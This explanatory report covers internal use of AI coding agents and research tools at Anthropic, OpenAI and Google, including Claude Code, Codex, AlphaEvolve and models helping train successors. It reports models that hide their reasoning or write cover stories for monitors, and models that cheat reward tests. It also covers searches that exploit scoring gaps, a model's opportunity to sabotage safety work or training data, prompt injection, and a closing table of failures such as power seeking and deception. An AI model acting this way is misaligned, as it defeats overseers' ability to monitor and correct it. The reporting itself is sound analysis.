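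A proof is better evidence of a model's ability than a score on a private test like CoBench, but it can be misleading about ordinary internal use. It records a model's greatest success and leaves out the failed attempts, how much computing the model used and how much of the work people did. It also shows little about whether the developer's engineers use the same model to write code. Phrases such as "internal model" and "research version" could refer either to a model that is only used internally or to an early version of a product that will go on sale a month later.

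The public heard of the algorithm in Anthropic's October result no more than 15 days after the model found it. Companies are evidently willing to reveal some abilities of an unreleased model almost immediately when the result brings them credit. By contrast, the Risk Report was already a month out of date when Anthropic published it.

### Should future models stay internal?

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported a debate within Anthropic, OpenAI and the wider research community over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Her account drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

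Their fears had two main technical causes. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning those rewards by cheating. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

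With so many sources, it is hard to doubt that the debate is real, but the sources can't show how staff opinion is divided, because people who talk to reporters are not a representative sample. The claim that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones is vague and doesn't fit Model 2, which was barely ahead of the models on sale that summer. The sources may have meant newer models, and the autumn's mathematical results make a wider gap plausible by November.

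A developer can keep a model internal and still let outsiders benefit from it. Mills described a proposal for companies to keep their most advanced models internal but offer access through products for businesses, science and mathematics. Anthropic already does something similar with Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it, although it runs on Mythos 5.1, a model that only vetted users can access directly.

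OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That addresses the worry about releasing models too soon, but not the proposal to keep them internal indefinitely. Anthropic addressed that proposal directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." METR had made the same argument in 2025. Anthropic also said that its responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of models, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

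## How did Claude Code and Codex become staff tools before launch?

Model 2 was a private model, but when Anthropic's engineers started using Claude Code in late 2024, only the tool was unreleased. Customers could already buy the model inside it. OpenAI's staff used forerunners of its Codex agent in early 2025, when both the tool and the model were probably unreleased.

### How a coding agent works

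A language model only produces text, so a coding agent pairs it with a program that can act on that text. The engineer describes a task, such as a bug to fix. The program sends the model this request and a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. The model's reply names a tool to use, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model selects the next step.

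To fix a bug, the agent typically searches the code, reads the relevant files, makes an edit and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again. The work usually ends in a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before merging it into the shared code.

Claude Code's permission settings determine which steps need a person's approval. The tool runs on the engineer's own computer, where a bad command could permanently delete files. Its creator, Boris Cherny, and its product manager, Cat Wu, explained the settings in *Claude Code*, a 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. The agent can always read files, but it needs approval to edit them or run tests. Users can approve some commands in advance, block others, or turn on a mode that accepts edits automatically. Cherny used that mode when the agent was writing tests, but he wanted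 a person watching when it ran more powerful commands. He also warned that hidden instructions in a web page could lead the model to write malicious code.

OpenAI relied more on isolation than Anthropic did. According to *Introducing Codex* (2025), each task ran in its own cloud sandbox with a copy of the user's code and, at launch, no internet access. The agent worked for one to 30 minutes, then returned its changes with logs of the commands and tests. Orosz reported in *How Claude Code is built* (2025) that Anthropic's team had considered a sandbox for Claude Code but ran it locally because that was simpler.

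### Claude Code inside Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers already had a tool for generating code, called Clyde, when Cherny joined in September 2024. In *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), an episode of The Pragmatic Engineer podcast, Cherny recalled writing his first pull request by hand. A colleague rejected it and told him to use Clyde instead. Clyde wasn't an agent and took about 40 seconds to start. Cherny needed half a day to learn it, but it then produced a working change on the first attempt.

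Claude Code began as Cherny's way of learning Anthropic's API, which outside developers use to access its models. He wrote a chat program for the terminal, where programmers type commands, so he wouldn't have to design a graphical interface. Then he let the model run commands and asked it what music he was listening to. It wrote a short script that looked up the answer in his music player. Once he also let it edit files, he was using it every day.

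Cherny gave the prototype to his team after about two days. The next day he found the engineer opposite him writing code with it, he said in The Light Cone's *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*. In November 2024 the team released a version to more staff. According to Orosz, about 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth.

Both percentages come from Orosz's interviews with Cherny, Wu and Sid Bidasaria, the second engineer on the project, so the people who built the tool supplied them. They also appear in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, a 2026 interview, but there the interviewer told Cherny he had read the five-day figure, so the interview is not a second source for it. Neither account gives the number of engineers at Anthropic or defines what counted as using the tool, so the 20% may include people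 who opened it only once.

Early use also involved less coding than the name suggests. Cherny told The Light Cone that the model was not yet very good at coding. He mostly had the agent operate Git, which tracks versions of code. Colleagues used it to run Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, and to write unit tests, where a mistake does less harm. Even at launch, Claude Code wrote only about 10% of his code. Anthropic was still writing most of its software without it, although half the engineers may well have been using it within a week.

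### Should Anthropic have kept it?

Cherny places the launch review in November or December 2024. He recalls that Dario Amodei looked at a nearly vertical chart of daily staff users and asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use the tool. Cherny answered that he had only posted about it and that people had told each other. The answer matters because adoption figures mean more when staff have a choice, but Cherny's memory is the only source for it. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) includes the same question, also as Cherny recalled it.

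By then staff were debating whether to release Claude Code. The argument for keeping it internal was that it made Anthropic's engineers more productive and would presumably help competitors' engineers just as much if released. Cherny confirmed the debate to Orosz but didn't say who took which side or how close the decision was.

Any advantage from keeping Claude Code internal would probably not have lasted. Orosz describes it as a thin shell around the model, which does almost all the work, and Anthropic was already selling the model. Programmers were also taking up rival coding products such as Cursor and Windsurf. A competent team elsewhere could have built something similar within months, as Cherny had. Nobody outside Anthropic could have built something similar to Model 2 that quickly, so the more recent argument over keeping models internal has higher stakes.

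Cherny's main explanation for the launch is that Anthropic wanted to study safety "in the wild". Real users can put a model in situations that researchers did not think to test in the laboratory. He told Platformer that Anthropic had long expected any product it made to involve coding, because a coding product would help it study safety and build better coding models.

He gave these accounts in 2026, when Claude Code was a large business and the safety explanation reflected well on the company. But he had told Latent Space something similar in 2025, that the tool was a research project for learning how people use agents. The research motive therefore looks genuine, though it is hard to believe it was the only one. Orosz put the tool's revenue at more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and at least some of the people at the review must have thought about sales.

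Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. Cherny built his first prototype about five months before the preview, and staff had used the tool widely for about three months by then.

### What Anthropic's teams did with it

*How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, a guide Anthropic wrote for organisations considering the tool, covers ten departments. In one case, the Kubernetes clusters of the data infrastructure team, which looks after the company's business data, had stopped starting new jobs. The team gave Claude Code screenshots of its monitoring dashboards, and the agent guided them through Google Cloud's menus to a warning that the system had run out of network addresses. Claude Code then supplied the commands to add more, and the team fixed the problem without calling in a networking specialist.

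The other case is closer to Anthropic's core work. Data scientists wanted to see how models were performing during reinforcement learning, but knew very little JavaScript or TypeScript, the usual languages for interactive charts. Claude Code wrote whole applications for them, including one of 5,000 lines, and they did not need to understand the code. These applications gave them permanent dashboards for comparing one model with the next, replacing the notebook charts they used to make and throw away.

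That is a sensible use, because a faulty chart can't bring down a product. It still carries some risk, because researchers use these dashboards to judge new models, and people who can't read the code will find it harder to notice when a chart is wrong.

Security engineers pasted planned infrastructure changes into Claude Code and asked whether they would regret making them. Finance staff with no programming experience described the steps of a report in plain English, and Claude Code carried them out. Claude Code's own developers asked it to add the keyboard shortcuts of Vim, a text editor, and estimated that it had written 70% of the finished code unsupervised.

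Anthropic drew these stories from interviews with enthusiastic users and did not date them, so they aren't proof of what staff were doing before February 2025. The data scientists compared the tool to a slot machine. They advised saving your work, letting the agent run for half an hour, and then either accepting the result or starting again, because a fresh attempt is often more likely to succeed than correcting the agent's mistakes.

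### Codex and the tools before it

OpenAI first used the name Codex in 2021 for a model that completed lines of code. The Codex agent it launched on 16 May 2025 grew out of two internal projects, which the agent's engineering lead, Thibault Sottiaux, described in Cerebral Valley's *OpenAI’s Codex Lets One Engineer Ship Like a Team of Ten*.

OpenAI first had two internal coding tools. One was a terminal tool based on o3. The program chose which code to show the model and asked for a solution in one go, so it was not really an agent. It had about 50 users soon after its internal release. The other was an agent that gathered its own information and worked in a virtual sandbox, and it grew to hundreds of users in early 2025. OpenAI then combined the two approaches under one team.

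Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on Codex and has since left OpenAI, wrote that the project went from its first line of code to launch in seven weeks, according to Gizmodo's *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost of Building OpenAI's Next Big Thing*, which puts the start in late March. The two accounts are consistent if French-Owen counted from the start of the combined project. In that case, staff would have used the launched version for less than seven weeks before launch, and its forerunners for perhaps a few months.

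In its launch-day post, OpenAI wrote that its technical teams had "started using" Codex as part of their daily work. Engineers mostly gave it repetitive, clearly defined jobs such as renaming things, reorganising code and writing tests. They also used it to fix bugs, draft documentation and investigate urgent faults. The post did not include the number of staff using Codex.

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, product lead Alexander Embiricos describes staff relying on Codex before the public had it. At one in the morning before the launch, the team had spent hours on a broken animation. An engineer described the fault to Codex and ran the same request four times. The first three attempts failed and the fourth worked. The stakes were low, since the team could have launched without the animation. A success rate of one in four is also useful only if someone can quickly tell which attempt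 is right.

*How OpenAI uses Codex*, published after the launch, gives a fuller account. It lists security, product engineering, frontend, API, infrastructure and performance engineering among the teams that used the agent daily. A backend engineer on ChatGPT had it replace every use of an outdated function and open the pull request, which took minutes instead of hours. A colleague on the desktop app had it work overnight on code with few tests and found new tests ready in the morning. The guide gives job titles but no names, and like Anthropic's guide, it is partly an advertisement.

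Sottiaux said around the end of 2025 that about 95% of OpenAI's software engineers used Codex, but that figure doesn't show how many used it before May.

### How do the two histories compare?

Anthropic's staff used Claude Code widely for about three months before launch, compared with less than seven weeks of internal use for the finished version of Codex. Including Codex's forerunners would narrow the gap, but then Claude Code's forerunner, Clyde, should be included too, and Anthropic's engineers had it by September 2024 at the latest.

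The evidence for Claude Code is more detailed but depends heavily on one person, Cherny. He has told the story consistently many times, but that isn't independent confirmation. Sottiaux, Embiricos and French-Owen have all given accounts of Codex, and French-Owen had left OpenAI by the time he wrote his. OpenAI also mentioned staff use on launch day, whereas Cherny was looking back. But the Codex accounts give fewer dates and only rough numbers of users. Neither company has published its usage records.

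Their stated motives differ too. Sottiaux said he became convinced in late 2024 that models would keep improving and that the bottleneck was getting them safely into use. Embiricos wanted to find out what programming would be like if people handed whole tasks to an agent instead of working alongside it. Neither mentioned a debate over keeping Codex internal. Competition is another plausible motive, because OpenAI's seven-week sprint began about a month after Anthropic released Claude Code, but neither man gave it as a reason.

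### What the developers learned from staff

Some of Claude Code's features began as staff habits. Engineers were writing notes about their projects and telling the model to read them, so the team made Claude Code load a notes file, CLAUDE.md, automatically. An engineer named Jeremy connected an early version of the tool to an internal feedback channel, where it read complaints and proposed fixes. It fixed enough of the problems to convince Cherny that this way of working was practical.

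After launch, staff still got changes first. Orosz reported 60 to 100 internal releases a day in 2025, compared with about one for customers. Wu said a message arrived in the staff feedback channel every five minutes, according to Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025). In a one-day trial, Cherny showed colleagues summaries of command output instead of the full text. They objected strongly, and he learned that people managing servers needed the detail.

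Staff are not typical customers, however. Anthropic's employees used Claude Code for free, while outside users were spending about $6 a day in 2025. The team later hid the details of which files the agent was reading, and tried the change internally for a month. Users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, still objected, so the team added a setting to restore the details.

Many people who tried an early version of Codex before launch did not find it very useful, although OpenAI's own staff did well with similar tools. Embiricos said the difference came from how people used the tools. OpenAI's engineers would start many tasks at once, or the same task several times, and keep whatever worked. The company redesigned its introduction for new users to encourage that habit. OpenAI learned from its staff how to present the product, but it could not have discovered the problem through them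 because they didn't have it.

### Private tools and private models

Cherny built the Claude Code prototype on the public API and told The Light Cone that he used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Customers had access to the same model throughout, but not to the tool.

With Codex, by contrast, OpenAI staff seem to have used o3 at least a few weeks before its release on 16 April 2025. Sottiaux's account suggests that the terminal tool came before the sprint that began in late March. OpenAI released the Codex agent on the same day as the model it ran on, codex-1, which was a version of o3 trained further on real programming tasks.

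Once Claude Code was on sale, Anthropic's staff also used it to work with unreleased models. The company's API team reported that their copies automatically switched to the latest research snapshots, so they noticed changes in a model under development during their normal work. Cherny used Opus 4.5 this way before its release in November 2025. He no longer needed his code editor, and about a month later he uninstalled it. OpenAI went further in early 2026, when it used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to help with that model's training.

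## What did Google do with AlphaEvolve before announcing it?

Google ran its data centres for more than a year on a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve before the public heard of the tool. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, built AlphaEvolve as a coding agent that takes a working program and searches for a better version of it. Its purpose is narrower than that of Claude Code or Codex, which engineers use for whatever job they have. By May 2025, Google had tried AlphaEvolve on its job scheduler, the code that trains and runs AI models, and the design of its own chips.

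### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explained in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google's white paper on the tool, that a user supplies a starting program and a scoring function. The starting program must run but can be very poor, and the user marks which parts of it AlphaEvolve may change. The scoring function is separate code that tests each candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

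AlphaEvolve then picks a program from its store of earlier attempts and puts it into a prompt with some other attempts, their scores and the user's instructions. A Gemini model proposes edits, each with a passage to remove and the code to replace it. AlphaEvolve makes the edits, scores the new program, adds promising results to the store and starts again. In the version Google described in 2025, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash produced most of the ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones.

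AlphaEvolve's program store keeps good programs that differ in features such as length and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), and lets separate groups of programs develop side by side. If AlphaEvolve reused only its highest-scoring program, the search would soon produce only small variations on it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with Gemini supplying the variation and the scoring function determining what survives. The Gemini models don't change during the search, so any progress is in the stored programs and the prompts built from them.

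Novikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve's components were necessary by removing some of them. On two mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve did worse when it kept returning to the original program instead of building on its own attempts. On one of those problems, it also did worse with a small model alone than with its usual mixture of models.

### Why a machine has to do the scoring

AlphaEvolve needs automatic tests because a search can produce thousands of candidates, too many for engineers to judge by hand. Language models also write code that looks right but is wrong, and the tests reject it before it can mislead later rounds. Novikov told VentureBeat that the team chose problems where it could automatically check any proposed solution and measure its quality. According to the white paper, this requirement is AlphaEvolve's main limitation, because it excludes experiments that people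 have to carry out by hand. AlphaEvolve can use a model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but its developers had not optimised it for that.

The scoring function is also the most likely source of failure in a search. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* warned that the search will exploit anything the function fails to measure. If the function rewards speed and the tests miss a rare error, the search may select a fast program that makes that error.

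Google DeepMind said it could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but getting a good result can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Scoring solutions is easier for Google's infrastructure, because engineers already measure how long a program takes or how much power a circuit uses.

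### The scheduling rule for Borg

Borg is the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs both processing power and memory, so a machine that has run out of one can't accept more jobs, even if it has plenty of the other. Engineers call the leftover capacity "stranded".

Suppose machine A has 8 free processors and 32 GB of free memory, and machine B has 16 free processors and 16 GB. A job arrives that needs 8 processors and 8 GB. A simple rule might put it on machine A, where it leaves the fewest processors idle. The job then takes all of A's processors and strands 24 GB of its memory. If the next job needs 4 processors and 24 GB, it has to wait, because A has no free processors and B has too little memory.

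The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives each machine a score, and Borg favours the machine with the highest. Let *c* be the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The last two terms together are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. The first job in the example gets these scores:

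| Machine | Share of free processors (*c*) | Share of free memory (*m*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | −5.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |

The job goes to B, which still has 8 processors and 8 GB free. Machine A is untouched, so the second job can start there immediately.

Google's old rule was surely less crude than the one in this example, but Novikov and colleagues did not describe it. The new rule is not the best one for every data centre. Its first two terms give higher scores to machines with a lot of room. A job that would exactly fill a machine scores −4 there, while a job that would take half of each free resource scores −3. Spreading jobs out could leave no machine empty enough for a very large job. Whether that matters depends on which jobs arrive, and AlphaEvolve fitted the rule to Google's jobs.

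For that reason the tests had to use Google's own data. During the search, a simulator rated each candidate on past records of jobs and machines. The team then tested the best candidate on newer records that the search had not used, found that it beat the existing rule, and installed it in all of Google's data centres. If the new rule scored machines badly, it could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg excludes those machines first.

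Measurements after installation agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. Novikov and colleagues did not explain how they separated the rule's effect from other changes in the data centres. The saving is still the best-supported of the internal results, because it rests on both a test with new data and measurements in real use. The white paper also prints the rule in full, so outsiders can examine its logic, though only Google can check the 0.7%.

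Google had considered training a neural network to do the scheduling. It chose AlphaEvolve partly because the result was a few lines of code that engineers could read, predict and repair.

### Two kernels and a chip circuit

Google's second use of AlphaEvolve was in training Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers) on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A kernel is a small program written to perform one such operation as fast as the chip allows. It has to cut big matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. Engineers had written rules for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve looked for better ones.

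The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve worked with half of the shapes, timing each proposed rule on real TPUs, and the team kept the other half to test whether the final rule worked more generally. The rule affects only how the kernel divides the work, so it could not change the arithmetic. It made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1% because the kernel accounts for a small part of training.

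Google put this rule into production. It also reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the engineering work to days, from several months according to the white paper and from weeks according to the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The saving was probably real, but neither figure looks like a careful measurement.

The attention kernel is the code a language model uses to relate the parts of a text to each other. AlphaEvolve edited this code after a compiler had generated and optimised it, a form that engineers rarely edit by hand. The test case was a heavily used model running on GPUs, the more common kind of AI chip. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster.

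Checking mattered more for the attention code than for the tile sizes, because an edit could change its output. The team compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The gains apply to running a trained model, not to training one. Google said it had deployed the scheduling and tile-size rules, but did not say so for the faster attention code.

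The TPU result is the weakest of the four. AlphaEvolve rewrote an arithmetic circuit's description in Verilog, a language chip designers use, to remove some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in a forthcoming chip. According to the white paper, however, design tools used later in the process independently found the same improvement. The paper gives no figure for the area or power saved, and if the other tools would have made the change anyway, AlphaEvolve may have saved almost nothing.

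Later descriptions were more enthusiastic. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) wrote in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* that AlphaEvolve had accelerated the design of the next TPUs. In May 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon. If Dean meant the circuit described in the white paper, he left out the paper's main qualification. He may have meant a later and better one, since by then Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design.

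### From private tool to product

Google announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025 and said that the Borg rule had been in production for over a year. The rule was therefore in use by May 2024, and AlphaEvolve must have existed in some form before then. That year can't be compared directly with Claude Code's months as a staff tool, because Anthropic's engineers were using the agent itself, whereas Google could have switched AlphaEvolve off in 2024 and kept using the rule.

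On 9 December 2025, Google Cloud began a private preview for selected customers. Google DeepMind's review *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published on 7 May, said the tool had gone from pilot tests to a core part of Google's infrastructure. It said AlphaEvolve had taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache, which stores data for quick access, a task that had previously taken people months. The tool had also reduced by 20% the extra disk writes Google's Spanner database makes for each piece of data, and had suggested compiler changes that cut the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. The review did not explain how Google tested any of these results, so they deserve less confidence than the scheduling figure.

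*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced the tool's release to all of Google's cloud customers on 9 July 2026. That was almost 14 months after Google first announced AlphaEvolve and at least two years after it began using the Borg rule. The method had become public much earlier, and other developers who read about AlphaEvolve built open-source systems on the same principle, such as OpenEvolve. They could not copy Google's simulator, its records of past jobs or its internal scoring functions, which arguably matter as much as the search method.

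Google has not disclosed when staff first used AlphaEvolve, how many had access before May 2025, or when it put the tile-size rule into production. It also has not said which model found the Borg rule. The white paper credits an early version of AlphaEvolve, and Google did not announce Gemini 2.0 until December 2024, so the Borg rule probably came from an older Gemini model.

Google has disclosed little about internal approval either. The white paper thanks people for "reviewing this work" on each use. Those thanked for the tile-size rule include Dean and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads Google DeepMind. But "this work" could mean the code, the decision to install it or just the write-up. Google did not explain who had to approve a machine-written rule before it began directing jobs in all its data centres, or whether it introduced the rule gradually.

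Google also published no record of failures. It came closest to giving a success rate in mathematics, where it tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems. The system matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. For its own infrastructure, Google reported four successes but not the number of attempts. It did not say how much computing the searches used, although saving 1% of Gemini's training time is probably worth far more than a few days of experiments. InfoQ noted that the 2026 product announcement also contained only figures from Google and its customers, with no independent benchmarks.

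### Did Gemini improve itself?

The white paper describes the tile-size rule as a new kind of case in which Gemini "optimizes its own training process". That is accurate for Gemini as a family of models, because Gemini models wrote the rule and Google used it to train Gemini models. But people use the term self-improvement for very different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) applies it both to systems that revise their own answers and to systems that carry out AI research. *AI Is Starting to Build Better AI*, a 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, quotes an older and stronger idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1966 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

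The argument for treating AlphaEvolve as a serious example of self-improvement is that every step of the loop already existed. AlphaEvolve works better with better Gemini models. It cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so Google could finish training the next model sooner or train it for longer, and that model could then power a better AlphaEvolve. Google was also using the improvement in production. The engineering time saved may matter more than the 1%, because new chips need new kernels and AlphaEvolve can repeat the work for each one.

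One objection is that people chose the kernel, built the scoring function and decided to use the result. Progress could still accelerate with people involved, though, if models did most of the work. The small size of the gain is a stronger objection. Cutting training time by 1% produces the same model slightly earlier, and that model is no better at finding the next improvement. Even ten successive savings of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%, and each would probably be harder to find than the last, because there are a limited number of ways to divide up a matrix.

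By 2025, AlphaEvolve was an example of self-improvement in the weak sense that Gemini had helped make Gemini cheaper to train. It was not evidence of the accelerating process Good had in mind. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and estimated that each cycle of improvement took months.

Google also suggested a more direct way to make Gemini more capable. Gemini produces better solutions inside AlphaEvolve than alone, so Google could train the next Gemini to match that performance without the search. This would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. Google presented this as a natural next step, not something it had done. The 2026 review listed neural network components and artificial training data among the things AlphaEvolve was helping to improve. Advances in either could make a model more capable as well as cheaper, but the review gave no figures and did not mention whether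 Gemini had benefited.

Kavukcuoglu, one of Google's leaders, later made a much larger claim in an interview published on 29 November 2026. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He linked it to the faster pace of Gemini releases, which included four Gemini 4 models that autumn. 羅's *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the interview, reported that he also said Google would not remove human oversight entirely.

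The interview doesn't establish how much the models contributed, but it is better evidence that the work has moved beyond the kind of problem AlphaEvolve handles, where a scoring function can evaluate each solution. 羅 describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping to write code, design experiments and analyse test results, and no scoring function can measure in advance whether an experiment is worth running.

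## What research work do developers give their own models?

Much of the work of building a model has no automatic score like the one AlphaEvolve needs. This work includes preparing data, fixing code that fails for obscure reasons, watching training runs for problems, testing the model for safety and choosing experiments. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had described their models helping throughout this process, although people still made most decisions about what to try.

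### Data, code and experiments

Developers use older models to produce training data for newer ones, so the older models' mistakes can carry over to the newer ones. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 heavily to produce such data, as well as Model 2.

Models also repair training systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimated that it would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic presumably picked a good example, but it is believable because Claude could test each guess immediately by checking whether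 the jobs still crashed.

Anthropic has a separate copy of Claude review proposed code changes before engineers merge them. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. But Claude also writes much of the code, and a reviewer built on the same model may miss the same bugs that Claude missed when writing it.

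Anthropic also tests how well its models run experiments. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes a set of correctness checks. The task is similar to AlphaEvolve's work on kernels. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times what two people work in a week, and their computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people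 chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Choosing the next step in a real investigation is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a mistake in choosing what to do next, then showed models the work up to that point and had them suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. Because the test included only cases where the researcher had chosen badly, the figure can't show that the model has better judgement in general.

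### What did GPT-5.3-Codex do for itself?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI described the model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself" and said the Codex team had used early versions in the model's training, deployment and evaluation.

Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the new model's training run. Codex tracked patterns throughout the run, analysed the quality of the model's interactions and proposed fixes. It also built applications that showed researchers how the model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models.

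Engineers preparing GPT-5.3-Codex for release used Codex to adapt the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and supplies it with text. When users ran into odd faults, engineers used Codex to help find errors in how the harness presented information to the model and to help explain why the system was reusing too little of its stored computation. During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic changed.

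As part of the evaluation work, a researcher wanted to know how much more GPT-5.3-Codex got done in each turn of a conversation. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, signs of progress, and positive and negative user replies. It ran them over all the session logs from early testing and reported that users were happier and that it made more progress with fewer questions. A data scientist also built new data pipelines with the model, and it summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes.

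"Creating itself" overstates the model's role, since early versions helped people improve later ones. The jobs on OpenAI's list are debugging, operations and analysis, and do not include choosing the model's design or deciding what it should learn. OpenAI often wrote only that staff used "Codex", so it is unclear how much of the work an older model did. It also gave no estimate of how long training would have taken without this help.

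An early GPT-4 had already helped train the released version by grading answers used in its training. By 2026, a model could also investigate a training run as an agent, reading logs and writing its own tools.

OpenAI's test results also make the claim look more modest. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI ruled out "High" capability at AI self-improvement, a level it equates to a good mid-career research engineer. One test uses 20 faults that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model gets the old code, logs and experiment data and has to explain the cause. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and about the same at reproducing engineers' changes to OpenAI's code. A small difference on 20 problems means little, but neither result shows the large improvement that the announcement might lead a reader to expect. The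 model may still have saved engineers a lot of time on easier faults.

Anthropic disclosed a similar practice in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day. Staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company recognised that a misaligned model could interfere with the systems meant to measure it, and that hurried teams might accept code they didn't fully understand. It judged the risk small because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 and thought its training methods unlikely to produce them. That judgement is reasonable only to the extent that the evidence came from tests the model had not helped to repair.

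### Mythos Preview's jobs and the permission it lacked

Two months later, Anthropic's Alignment Risk Update on Mythos Preview listed broader internal uses. Staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. Its uses spanned research and development, model training, security and product safeguards. People interacted with it often in some of these settings but not in others.

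Anthropic considered Mythos Preview highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take an unaided specialist hours or days. It considered the model reliable at a smaller set of simpler tasks. The update lists kinds of work but gives no quantities, so it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's model training depended on Mythos Preview.

The model could use computing resources on its own, but it did not have permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine which people and programs can reach each system. It therefore had no authorised way to give itself or another agent wider access.

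Anthropic acknowledged that, despite this restriction, Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried the company, including weakening safety research, planting flaws in code and corrupting the training data of future models. It also wrote that the model's skill at engineering and hacking made it better at getting around restrictions. Withholding one permission could do little to support the safety argument, and Anthropic relied mainly on evidence about the model's behaviour and on monitoring.

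### Agents as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests whether models get good results when they do safety research, using ten faults that public benchmarks can already measure. Chen did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Kirchner is at Anthropic and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley.

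| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States under pressure what it has privately treated as false |
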